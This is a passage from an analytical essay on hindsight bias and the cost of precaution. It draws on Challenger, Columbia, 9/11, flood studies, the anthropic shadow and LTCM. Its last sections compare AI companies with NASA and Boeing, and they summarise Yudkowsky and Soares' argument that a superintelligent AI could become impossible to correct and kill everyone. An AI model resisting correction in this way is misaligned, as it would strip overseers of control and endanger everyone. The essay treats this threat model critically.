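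1. Estimate the total risk of a past flight with the final risk model, which includes what NASA learned from both accidents.
2. Estimate the risk again as if neither accident had happened. To do this, replace the chances of a debris strike and a booster failure with the much lower values that analysts gave once NASA had dealt with those dangers.
3. Divide the larger estimate by the smaller one.

If the total risk on Challenger's last flight was 1 in 10, a careful assessment in January 1986 would have put it at about 1 in 50, so the total risk would have been about 5 times the assessed risk. By the 87th flight, that ratio had fallen to about 3.

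The weak point is the second step, which assumes that analysts in 1986 would have thought the boosters as safe as they later became. Thiokol's engineers certainly wouldn't have agreed, but official assessments of the risk were low. A study done for NASA immediately after the accident put it at only 1 in 78, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

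Benjamin and colleagues could rely less on a model for rockets that have failed often, because they could compare early failure rates with later ones. Early on, the total risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and three times for the American Atlas. The American Delta rocket had no such gap, because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The chance of losing a rocket typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers removed each fault after it appeared.

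Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, also found that new rockets fail far more often than risk models predict. They explain that the models usually describe a mature vehicle, after tests and earlier flights have removed many of its faults.

Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a safety margin to the calculated risk of any new system. They would roughly double the figure for a system with familiar technology and little time pressure. If the technology is new, managers are in a hurry, and cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, they would multiply it by about five, so a calculated risk of 1 in 500 becomes 1 in 100. For projects under extreme pressure, they would multiply it by up to ten. These multipliers come from a handful of programmes, most of them in spaceflight, so they are rough guides at best.

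A margin of this kind shows how much danger may be missing but not where to look for it, so it favours measures that work against many dangers at once. After Columbia, NASA photographed the shuttle's surface in orbit so that astronauts could repair damage from foam. The photographs would also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids and orbiting debris. Such a precaution lowers the cost of a general policy because nobody has to buy a separate remedy for each warning.

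Ranking warnings by calculated probability would probably have put O-ring erosion and foam strikes too low, because both were underappreciated even though they had left visible damage on earlier flights. Giving priority to damage that the designers had never expected would have caught both, but the shuttle had so many anomalies that this rule would also have caught many harmless ones.

A sensible precaution against one hazard can make another worse. When NASA obeyed an order to stop using Freon, an ozone-depleting CFC, to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80 percent. Any assessment of acting on every warning should count such side effects.

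### When precautions compete

Even a large NASA programme is small compared with the American economy, so society can judge it separately from other spending. Measures against global catastrophes may be too expensive to judge separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that, in that case, it can be a mistake to avert every catastrophe whose prevention would be worth its cost if judged alone.

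In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, two catastrophes are certain to happen later, and each would halve what people then have to live on. Averting either one takes 35 percent of people's income, now and later. They measure welfare as minus the sum of 1/income now and 1/income later, so a given loss hurts more when people are poorer. A number closer to zero is better.

| Catastrophes averted | Income now | Income later | Welfare |
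|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Suppose people face two catastrophes, and averting each one costs 35 percent of income. If they assumed that one would happen and considered only the other, they would give up as much as 40 percent of their income to avert that other one, so each looks worth averting on its own. But paying to avert one leaves them poorer, which makes a second payment a greater sacrifice. They would then give up only a third of their remaining income to avert the second catastrophe, which is less than the price. The best choice is to avert one and accept the other.

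The same thing can happen with many small threats, which are closer to a long list of warnings. Suppose people would give up 2 percent of their income to avert each threat, and averting it costs 1.5 percent. In the main version of Martin and Pindyck's model, the best number to avert is only 17, however many threats there are, even though each would be worth averting on its own. Averting 50 would be worse than averting none. If people are more averse to risk, the best number can fall to six.

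This gives premise 4 its strongest support, because it describes a world in which each precaution is worthwhile on its own but the full set is ruinous. How far it applies depends on the total cost. Martin and Pindyck made rough estimates for seven threats, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism, climate change and earthquakes. Averting all seven would cost about 16 percent of income and still leave people better off than averting none. The best policy was to avert five, leaving out climate change and earthquakes. With greater risk aversion, the best policy included climate change but left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They call the numbers speculative, and a result that depends this much on the assumed risk aversion shouldn't decide anyone's priorities.

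The model also assumes that people survive each catastrophe. A second threat makes it more valuable to avert the first, because a loss hurts people more if they are already poorer. In the example, people would give up 40 percent of their income to avert one catastrophe if the other threat existed, but only 33 percent if it didn't. But preventing one cause of extinction is worth less if another will probably kill everyone anyway, as the budget problem from Elga and colleagues showed.

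### Warnings before Pearl Harbor and 11 September

Intelligence agencies face the problem of premise 4 every day, because they receive far more warnings than they can follow up. Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quoted on Pearl Harbor, argued in her 1962 history of the attack that American officials had plenty of signals pointing to it but couldn't pick them out from the noise. The noise included reports that pointed elsewhere, to a Japanese attack on the Philippines, Malaya or the Soviet Union.

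Some of that noise was accurate. Japan attacked the Philippines and Malaya within hours of Pearl Harbor, so acting on those reports would have been worthwhile too. Other warnings called for conflicting precautions. The army's commander in Hawaii feared sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them easily, which made them much easier to bomb.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 knew Wohlstetter's work, tried to avoid judging by hindsight, and blamed a "failure of imagination". Another commenter thought this explanation was about as useful as a horoscope. The explanation has the same weakness as Taleb's similar one, because officials would still have had to rank the attacks they imagined.

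But the commission also described more specific failures. CIA officers learned in early 2000 that a suspected member of al Qaeda had an American visa, but his name did not reach the watch list until late August 2001. By then he was already in the country, and he became one of the hijackers. Putting a name on a watch list costs very little. If it cost $1,000 and could prevent an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, it would be worth doing for any suspect with more than a 1 in 10 million chance of carrying out such an attack. Listing every such suspect would have been cheap even with thousands of names.

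Yudkowsky asked what other fifty things counterterrorism officials were worried about. Part of the answer is in a briefing from 6 August 2001, which told President Bush that the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations related to Osama bin Laden. The commission later found that this number was inflated and included closed cases. Even so, there were probably dozens of comparable leads about al Qaeda alone, which supports premise 3. But the FBI was already paying to investigate many of them, so following up the rest may not have cost much more.

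The commenter Andrew accused Yudkowsky of a possible "bias-correction bias", or assuming a bias was at work just because it could explain the criticism. Andrew argued that organisations do make mistakes and that better planning would prevent some of them. Yudkowsky answered that people talk about mistakes that could have been anticipated, but "they don't seem to be anticipated."

This answer is weak because mistakes that people anticipate rarely become famous. NASA found the cracked fuel duct and stopped flying, for example, and few people outside the agency remember it. Anyone who uses hindsight to excuse a failure should be able to name other warnings that looked as serious at the time and show that acting on all of them would have cost more than the expected loss. They probably couldn't show this for the watch list, and for the Challenger launch the record suggests that acting on every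 such warning would have cost less.

Another commenter used Yudkowsky's argument to defend Marie Curie. A friend had said that Curie should have known better than to handle radioactive material carelessly, and the commenter replied that guarding equally against every unknown danger would have been too expensive. That is a fair defence of her work in 1898, when nobody knew that radium was harmful. But in 1901 her husband Pierre reported that he had deliberately burned his arm with it. This gave her a specific warning, and keeping the radium behind a screen would not have cost much.

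## What can past disasters show about a catastrophe that has never happened?

Yudkowsky's fifth premise extends the argument from one spacecraft to all of humanity. Whether that works depends on what people want to learn from the spacecraft. They can use a past disaster to estimate how often similar disasters happen, to prove that something can happen, or to find out what people give up by being cautious. Each use requires a different kind of similarity between the old case and the new one, so a disaster can be good evidence for one purpose and useless for another.

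### Three uses of a past disaster

Estimating how likely an outcome is from past cases requires a reference class, which is the set of cases to count. These cases must come from much the same process as the new one, and they must include those that ended well. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5 percent. That rate would have been a reasonable first guess for one more shuttle flight, but not for a flight of a different rocket.

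Human extinction has never happened, but that fact can only limit how high the risk has been. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. If the chance of a war that killed everyone had been 5 percent a year, humanity would have had less than a 2 percent chance of surviving those years, so its survival is good evidence against a risk that high. At 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving would have been about 45 percent. Humanity's survival therefore can't rule out a risk of 1 percent a year, which would add up to a 63 percent chance of extinction over a century.

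A single case proves that something can happen. Challenger proves that managers can hear their own engineers advise against a launch and go ahead anyway. The case is relevant to other organisations only if the same causes are present, but some of them, such as deadlines and a chain of command, can also exist in a laboratory. Challenger refutes the claim that no competent organisation would behave this way, but it doesn't show how many would. A lack of precedent doesn't prove that something is impossible, since no shuttle had been lost in flight before 1986.

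A lesson about the cost of caution carries over from one danger to another only if their warnings are about as numerous, as hard to rank and as expensive to act on. The dangers themselves can be quite different. Two threats could be equally deadly even though one comes with three credible warnings and the other with three thousand. Premise 5 is a claim about the cost of caution, and Challenger offers two different lessons about it. Delaying one launch would have cost little, but making the whole shuttle safe would have been expensive. Deciding whether to run one risky experiment next week is like deciding whether to delay the launch, while planning to protect humanity from every danger this century is more like overhauling the shuttle.

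In *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks*, Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser (2010) sort risks by whether they have ever occurred and whether anyone has thought of them. They call a risk "contemplated" if people recognise it but it has never occurred, and "virgin" if it has never occurred and nobody has thought of it. Extinction through nuclear war is a contemplated risk. Kousky and colleagues also argue that people respond to these types of risk in predictably different ways, so the way people handle floods may be a poor guide to how they would handle a threat that has never occurred.

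### How far a rocket resembles a threat to humanity

The most obvious objection to the comparison with a rocket is that NASA could learn from a failure and fly again, whereas humanity would get no second attempt. After losing Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint that had failed and made 87 more safe flights before it lost Columbia. People can still learn from smaller failures of the same kind, and often do, but only up to a point. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* compared 45 pairs of floods or droughts, each pair in the same area, and found that risk management generally reduced the harm. But when the later event was much more hazardous than the earlier one, it almost always did more harm, for example because the water rose above the level the levees were designed for. There were only two success stories, both with better governance and heavy investment.

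Lessons from small failures may therefore apply poorly to a much larger one, even in places that can rebuild and try again. This strengthens the case for precaution, because a plan to fix the fault after the first catastrophe won't work if nobody survives.

The harm from losing a shuttle is also limited. It kills seven people, destroys an expensive vehicle and stops flights for a few years, while extinction would kill everyone and prevent all future generations from existing. With about 8 billion people alive, a programme that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives on average, even if future people don't count. At an illustrative $1 million per life, the programme would be worth paying up to $800 billion for.

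But a loss that large can make almost any scare seem worth acting on, even an invented one. Even an unbounded loss strengthens the case only for precautions that probably reduce the total risk of extinction. A programme that lowers one extinction risk by 1 in 10,000 and raises another by 2 in 10,000 is a mistake however much human survival is worth.

Another difference is that Thiokol's engineers knew which part worried them and had a physical explanation for why cold would make it worse. For many threats to humanity, nobody can name the part that will fail. This weakens the case for spending on a narrow remedy, which may address the wrong problem, and strengthens the case for remedies that work against many dangers. Yudkowsky suspects that people prefer narrow remedies, and might pay more for diplomacy to prevent one country from attacking with some future weapon than for a defence that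 would stop the same attack from anywhere. The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly criticised the US government for guarding particular targets against film-like terrorist plots while taking resources from emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

Some threats to humanity are less obscure, though. Astronomers understand how an asteroid moves and what it would do on impact, perhaps better than Thiokol understood its joint, so for a threat like this the difference largely disappears.

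Thiokol could also compress rubber in a laboratory and fire a booster on a test stand, but nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. The best reply is that people can often test parts of the problem. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, which is good evidence that deflection can work. Such tests can also mislead, as the successful cold tests did before the Challenger launch.

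Being unable to test a danger is a reason to delay an irreversible step, at least while research might still settle the question. It is a weaker reason to run a permanent programme, because the people running it may never learn whether it has any effect, and they can't reasonably demand proof from sceptics when they have none themselves.

The last objection, that people at NASA could see what a delay had achieved, is only partly true. If the managers had waited for a warm day and the shuttle had flown safely, nobody would have known that the wait had saved seven lives. But the boosters usually came back, so engineers could inspect the O-rings and see whether flights in warmer weather did less damage. Some precautions against global catastrophe have similar measures of progress, such as the share of large asteroids that astronomers have found, but others have none. The lack of a measure doesn't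 change a precaution's value, but it makes the precaution harder to fund and easier to waste money on. It also weakens the case for an open-ended delay, since nobody can say when the delay has achieved its purpose.

A general policy of caution is worth more when the possible loss is irreversible and unlimited, but it also costs more when faults are unknown and tests are missing. Premise 5 is only about the cost. It is plausible because a policy for all of humanity would have to cover more possibilities than NASA's did, but nobody has listed the warnings or priced the remedies. A long list of threats to humanity wouldn't by itself establish the premise, because it could be inflated, as NASA's lists were.

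### Disasters without a comparison group

Studies of many disasters may be better evidence than a single shuttle disaster. The physicist Didier Sornette reports that he and Dmitry Chernov examined more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and Fukushima. According to Sornette's *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), the disasters had strikingly similar causes, with signs of danger suppressed because of fear of blame, bad incentives and organisational culture. Chernov and Sornette's *Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment* (2016) describes about 25 of the cases in detail.

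Five hundred cases are enough to prove that organisations can conceal risks, but they don't show how dangerous concealment is. Measuring that would require a comparison group of similar projects that ended well, and Sornette doesn't mention one. Choosing cases because of how they ended, known as selection on outcomes, produces a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the observable cases are not a fair sample of all cases.

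Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and that managers ignored a warning in 9 of those 10. How strongly an ignored warning predicts disaster depends on how many of the other 990 projects also had one, as the table shows.

| Uneventful projects with an ignored warning | Chance of disaster after an ignored warning | Chance of disaster without one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
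| 45% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 9% | 9.2% | 0.1% |

If 90 percent of the uneventful projects also had ignored warnings, an ignored warning doesn't help us predict disaster. If only 9 percent did, an ignored warning is a serious danger sign. Someone who has studied only the disasters can't tell which row of the table describes the real world.

The missing cases are hard to collect. In *The hazard of concealing risk*, Sandberg (2016) points out that concealment may go unnoticed when no disaster prompts a thorough investigation. Suppose the first row of the table is correct, but researchers find only a third of the ignored warnings in uneventful projects and so record 30 percent instead of 90. An ignored warning would then seem to make disaster about twenty times as likely, even though it made no difference.

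Hindsight can also distort the disaster cases. Sornette writes that the Challenger engineers had data showing that damage increased sharply at lower temperatures, and that managers ignored the trend. The engineers did fear the cold, but they lacked the temperature data to show such a trend, as Robison and colleagues argued. If researchers who know the outcome simplify other cases in the same way, they will record some honest disagreements in the database as concealment.

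Chernov and Sornette also wrote a chapter on successful risk information management. Good examples can show managers what to imitate, but researchers can't estimate the missing rate from successes chosen for being instructive either. To estimate it, they would have to choose projects before knowing how they ended, such as every large dam or chemical plant that opened in a given year.

Records of near misses also help. Public databases of AI incidents mainly capture conspicuous events, so *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging failures that people catch in time. It separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm. Aviation has a well-established system for reporting near misses confidentially. NASA's count of in-flight failures of critical parts was also a partial record of this kind.

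Even a fair comparison could mislead. A badly funded project might ignore more warnings and also fail more often, without one causing the other. The same paper describes a way to check how strong such a hidden cause would have to be. If disasters are RR times as common among projects with ignored warnings, the hidden cause has to raise the chance of both an ignored warning and a disaster by a factor of at least

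RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If disasters are twice as common where warnings were ignored, poor funding could explain the whole difference only if it made ignored warnings and disasters each at least about 3.4 times as likely.

Researchers cannot study past cases of human extinction, because there are none. They could still measure how often organisations ignore warnings that later prove right, or how often a failure in a dangerous laboratory gets past the first safeguard. Those rates would help to estimate how likely single steps towards a catastrophe are, though people would still have to judge how the steps combine.

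### The anthropic shadow

People can also observe only a past that their species survived, so the historical record cannot include human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on this record will therefore underestimate the risk of events that could have wiped them out.

One example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago and, according to one speculative hypothesis, reduced humanity to about a thousand people. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 planets like Earth, each planet has a 50 percent chance of such an eruption in a given million years, and its inhabitants have a 10 percent chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption. Of the other 500, only about 50 keep their inhabitants. That leaves about 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption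 in their past. If the inhabitants took this 9 percent as the true chance of an eruption, their estimate would be 5.5 times too low.

With P for the chance of an eruption and Q for the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors who find one is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

As Q approaches zero, so does this share, however large P is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should have any confidence in historical estimates of events that would certainly kill everyone. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had used the same numbers and added the example of an asteroid between 10 and 20 km across that struck the Earth about 65 million years ago. If it had been much smaller, mammals might never have taken over from the dinosaurs, and if it had been much larger, nothing that could evolve into humans might have survived. Humans were therefore bound to find a moderate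 catastrophe at that point in their past.

The anthropic shadow should matter most for dangers that people estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as supervolcanoes. Astronomers can search for dangerous asteroids directly and watch stars explode in other galaxies, so their estimates depend much less on Earth having survived. The distant past holds little evidence about most man-made dangers, because the technologies are new.

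Particle colliders are an exception, because they imitate something that also happens in nature. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees found it very unlikely that a collider could set off a change in the vacuum of space that would destroy the Earth, since cosmic rays had struck the Earth and the Moon with far more energy than a collider's for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because nobody would be here to notice if a cosmic ray had destroyed the Earth. They prefer the method in Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which uses the ages of planets. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed relatively late, which suggests that these catastrophes happen less than once per billion years in a volume the size of our galaxy.

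#### Does the shadow exist?

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) that the problem is an illusion. He accepts that survivors see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but points out that long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose people know that their ancestors lived through 11 periods in which there was exactly one eruption in total, and that their ancestors had a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period, as in the example above, or 1 in 11, as the record suggests.

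| Evidence | Its probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Its probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by a factor of 281 |
| There was one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by a factor of 3.9 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by a factor of 72 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. If the true chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2, survivors should expect a record with one eruption in 11 periods. But they would almost certainly have died already in a world that dangerous, so their survival is much stronger evidence against that chance than the record is for it. Together, the record and their survival favour a chance of 1 in 11 over 1 in 2 by a factor of 72. Getting heads once in 11 coin flips would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over an even chance by the same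 factor. The 10 percent chance of surviving the eruption doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same whether eruptions are common or rare.

The factor of 5.5 therefore correctly describes what survivors should expect to find if they already know that the chance is 1 in 2. But survivors who know only the record have to infer the chance from it.

Thomas thinks the anthropic shadow seems convincing because it resembles cases in which the evidence really is useless. A woman who fishes with a net with six-inch holes learns nothing from her catch about the smaller fish in the pond. A man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their age. But if he had chosen the ten people when they were young, their long lives would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas argues that it would be wrong to assume humanity is like the centenarians, since nobody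 went looking for a planet that had survived.

Thomas supports this with an imaginary Martian who studies the history of eruptions on Earth but is safe from them. The Martian could have discovered that life on Earth had died out, so no shadow affects her estimate. A human who knows the same history has essentially the same evidence, and Thomas sees no reason for the two to disagree about the chance of an eruption.

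Thomas assumes that people should match their expectations to known chances even when an event affects how many observers there will be. This is open to dispute, because some theories of how to reason about one's own existence imply otherwise. But *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* argues that the anthropic shadow is mistaken under both of the main theories. In one, people reason as if they were a random member of all the observers who actually exist; in the other, they also treat a world as more likely the more observers it contains. The critics of the anthropic shadow seem to have the better case, mainly because its defenders take survival for granted and then don't count it as evidence.

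If they are right, the long history of our species is evidence about natural dangers. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the natural extinction risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, they would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting that long. The neglectful civilization in *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* would also have learned from its survival that asteroids probably don't strike its planet often. It would still be wrong to think that neglect would protect it from an asteroid already on its way.

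By the same reasoning, people can count the absence of a nuclear war since 1945 as evidence, but it is weak evidence because it covers only 80 years. For a technology that is five years old, the record is nearly worthless whether or not an anthropic shadow affects it.

### The worst flood so far

People also misuse good records, for example by treating the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. Robert Kates based this finding on interviews in the early 1960s with owners of homes and businesses on the flood plain of LaFollette, Tennessee, which had flooded badly in 1950, and on a comparison with five other towns. Yudkowsky quotes his conclusion that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience".

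Most of the people Kates interviewed in LaFollette saw the 1950 flood as part of a pattern, and people who expected to lose money in future floods generally tried to do something about it. Towns with repeated floods had developed elaborate defences. Experience seems to have led people to prepare, but only for the kind of flood they had already seen.

The effect of experience also fades. Gallagher (2014), in *Homeowners forget about past floods when assessing flood risk*, found that homeowners raise their estimate of the risk after a flood but later forget the flood, so the next one catches them unprepared. People who do think about floods may still misjudge the damage. *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks* found that residents of New York City's flood plains typically underestimated how much a flood would cost them. If a family thinks a flood would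 cost $20,000 when it would cost $60,000, a worthwhile precaution can seem to cost three times what it is worth, even if they know exactly how likely a flood is.

Protection against small floods can increase the average damage from flooding. A 1978 study by Ian Burton and colleagues, cited by Yudkowsky, reported that dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to take fewer precautions. Suppose a river floods every 5 years and does $1 million of damage each time, an average of $200,000 a year. A levee then stops all but one flood every 50 years, and people build houses behind it. If that one flood does $20 million of damage, the average rises to $400,000 a year, even though most residents have never seen the river leave its banks.

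A flood can be worse than the worst one on record. Someone who plans for a pandemic no worse than the influenza of 1918 makes the same mistake as people on a flood plain who treat the worst past flood as the limit. Preparing only for disasters that have happened before leaves out human extinction altogether. The flood studies lend some support to Yudkowsky's view that people underestimate the risk of extinction, but the support is limited because the people studied had at least seen a river rise, whereas human extinction has no precedent.

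### Rare and extreme events

A short record is most misleading when a few rare events cause most of the harm. Taleb calls such events black swans if they were unexpected. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an investment that has a 98 percent chance of earning $10 and a 2 percent chance of losing $1,000. It loses $10.20 on average, but it has an even chance of earning money 34 times in a row. An investor who saw only such a run would think the investment safe.

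Something similar happened to Long-Term Capital Management, an American investment fund whose founders included two winners of the Nobel Prize in economics. The fund had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own money, so a fall of less than 4 percent in its investments would ruin it. In 1998 a financial crisis in Asia and Russia moved markets in ways that were practically impossible according to the fund's model, which was based on historical data. The fund lost more than $500 million in a single day.

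The founders later called the market conditions a "10-sigma event", meaning a change ten standard deviations from the average. If markets followed a bell curve, a change that large in one direction would have a chance of about 1 in 100 billion trillion. A wrong model is a far more likely explanation. Suppose the founders had given their model only a one in a million chance of being badly mistaken, and that such a change had a one in a thousand chance of happening if it was. Even then, seeing the change should have made them practically certain that the model was mistaken.

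This applies to estimates of existential risk too. If a model gives a one in a billion chance of catastrophe, the chance of an error in the model probably contributes more to the real risk than that figure does. But an error could also mean that the danger doesn't exist, so uncertainty about the model isn't enough to show that a particular threat is serious.

Sornette disputes that the biggest crises are unforeseeable. He argues that the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 had recognisable precursors, such as accelerating growth and different investments rising together, and says that his group warned of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of large falls in the Chinese stock market. A list of successful warnings has the same weakness as a list of disasters, because judging the method also requires knowing how many warnings came to nothing. People also learned to recognise these precursors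 from many earlier crashes. Sornette thinks that systems as different as ecosystems and brains give similar signals before they change abruptly. If so, some of the signals might also precede a new kind of catastrophe, but there would be no past examples to confirm it.

Taleb and Yudkowsky recommend preparing for surprises in general. For Long-Term Capital Management, that could have meant borrowing less. With half as much debt, it could have survived a fall of about 7 percent, whichever country the trouble came from. The fund could have done this without predicting the Russian default, but its profits would have been lower in every good year before it.

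## How well do rocket and reactor accidents fit the case of advanced AI?

Some writers compare the companies that build advanced AI with the organisations behind past accidents, such as NASA in 1986. Others compare the technology itself with a space probe or a nuclear reactor, where one mistake can be irreversible. The first comparison could hold even if AI is nothing like a rocket, since managers can overrule their specialists in any industry.

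### Organisations that drift towards failure

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* applies Vaughan's account of Challenger to AI companies and adds two accidents. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Contradictory readings misled the operators about the reactor's condition, and part of its core melted. Staff had become used to handling small faults informally because they couldn't treat every one as a crisis, so what they knew never reached people who could have acted on it.

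Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Software meant to correct the engines' effect on handling pushed the nose down when a single sensor gave false data. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis for the regulator.

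The paper finds four mechanisms in these accidents and claims that all four are at work in AI companies.

| Mechanism | Example from the accidents | Claimed counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Competition makes safety tests look like delays |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles kept returning with damaged O-rings | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as proof of safety |
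| Structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps warnings from decision makers | Reports of faults at Three Mile Island went nowhere | Safety researchers' concerns may not affect releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing staff helped to certify Boeing's aircraft | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety rules |

The paper says it chose these accidents because investigators documented them thoroughly. It says they show how the mechanisms work, not how often the mechanisms end in failure. It also cites a review of 33 studies that found the same drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But if the same drift occurs in organisations that never have a disaster, we can't use the mechanisms to tell which AI company is in danger.

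The paper also calls it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. This is too strong, because each safe flight of a shuttle was some evidence that its next flight would be safe. The inference is weaker for AI, where each new model is more capable than the last, so it still makes sense to recommend, as the paper does, that companies produce new evidence of safety for every generation of models.

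The paper acknowledges that the comparison has limits. An engineer can measure how far gas has burned into an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour by an AI model is a fault at all. AI companies also employ safety teams and talk about the dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did. The paper argues that awareness doesn't help if the organisation stays the same, but acknowledges that this is hard to verify.

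Safety researchers have resigned in public, and companies have rewritten their safety policies, which could mean either that standards are slipping or that the companies are learning. The paper suggests a way to tell which without waiting for a disaster. Policies should change after new safety findings if companies are learning, and loosen after a competitor's move if standards are slipping.

Most of the paper's remedies don't depend on knowing which fault will be fatal. They include safety staff who can stop a release, written answers to every safety objection, anonymous reporting as in aviation, and outside investigators. These measures are probably cheap compared with making a separate repair for each warning. Requiring proof of safety before every release could cost much more, because a company that can't produce the proof would have to stop. The paper doesn't estimate either cost.

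### The same accidents without extinction

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on several of the same disasters but reject the idea of existential risk from AI. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They argue that safety depends on the whole system, including its users and their incentives, so an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. In one of their examples, an American healthcare program used patients' past costs to judge how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the program underestimated how much care they needed, and would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

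Kroll and colleagues think talk of hypothetical future AI distracts from how real systems fail. They also deny that AI is new enough to require a new concept of safety. Their examples support studying companies and users as well as models, but those examples do not establish an upper limit on how bad an accident could be. They describe safety as work that is never finished, which assumes that people survive each failure and can carry on.

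They also write that the dangers behind such disasters were well known beforehand. That is partly true of Challenger, but Yudkowsky's third premise is about how many other dangers were equally well known, and we can't learn that from a collection of disasters.

Careless retellings can change what an accident seems to teach. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey meant as a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that "a missing O-ring seal" caused the loss of Challenger. The O-rings were in place but failed in the cold. The difference matters because a checklist would catch a missing part. They conclude that technology requires precision and thorough validation, but Thiokol had tested cold O-rings, and its engineers cited the danger when they argued against the launch. Calling the seal "missing" makes a decision to accept a known problem look like an oversight with an easy fix, which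 is the mistake described in Yudkowsky's second premise.

*Unsafe at any AUC* makes a less important error when it says that Feynman showed Congress how a cold O-ring would fail. He gave the demonstration at a hearing of the presidential commission, where he put a clamped piece of O-ring rubber in iced water.

### Space probes and reactors

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They compare AI with space probes to illustrate the gap between the conditions in which engineers can test a technology and those in which it has to work. Engineers can test a probe on Earth, but they can't reach it after launch. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, and investigators could only infer why. In this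 analogy, testing weaker models is like testing a probe on the ground, and an AI powerful enough to resist correction is like a probe after launch.

The book uses reactors to illustrate a process that is fast, feeds on itself and leaves little room for error. In a reactor running at steady power, each generation of neutrons is as large as the last. About 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium fuel emerge after a delay, typically of several seconds. As long as the chain reaction needs these late neutrons to grow, power rises slowly enough for people to control it. Beyond that margin it can grow on the prompt neutrons alone. If there are 10,000 generations a second and each is 0.1 percent larger than the last, power multiplies by

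1.001¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

in one second, unless something slows it. At Chernobyl in 1986, a surge of this kind destroyed the reactor within seconds.

These examples illustrate the kind of problem Yudkowsky and Soares think AI poses, but they aren't evidence that AI poses it. That would take evidence that AI could become impossible to correct and that nobody would notice in time. Some projects with only one chance also succeed. The James Webb Space Telescope had 344 single points of failure, any of which could have ruined the mission, and it began work in 2022 without a repair. This suggests that a first attempt can work, but the telescope cost about $10 billion, launched more than a decade late, and relied on physics that its engineers understood far better than anyone understands advanced AI.

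Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin* makes a point closer to the argument about hindsight. He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that turned out to work. He thinks people with this book could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. The finished solution might therefore look as easy as replacing an O-ring, but people without the textbook would also have to spend effort on all the ideas that fail.

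### Why machine learning may be different

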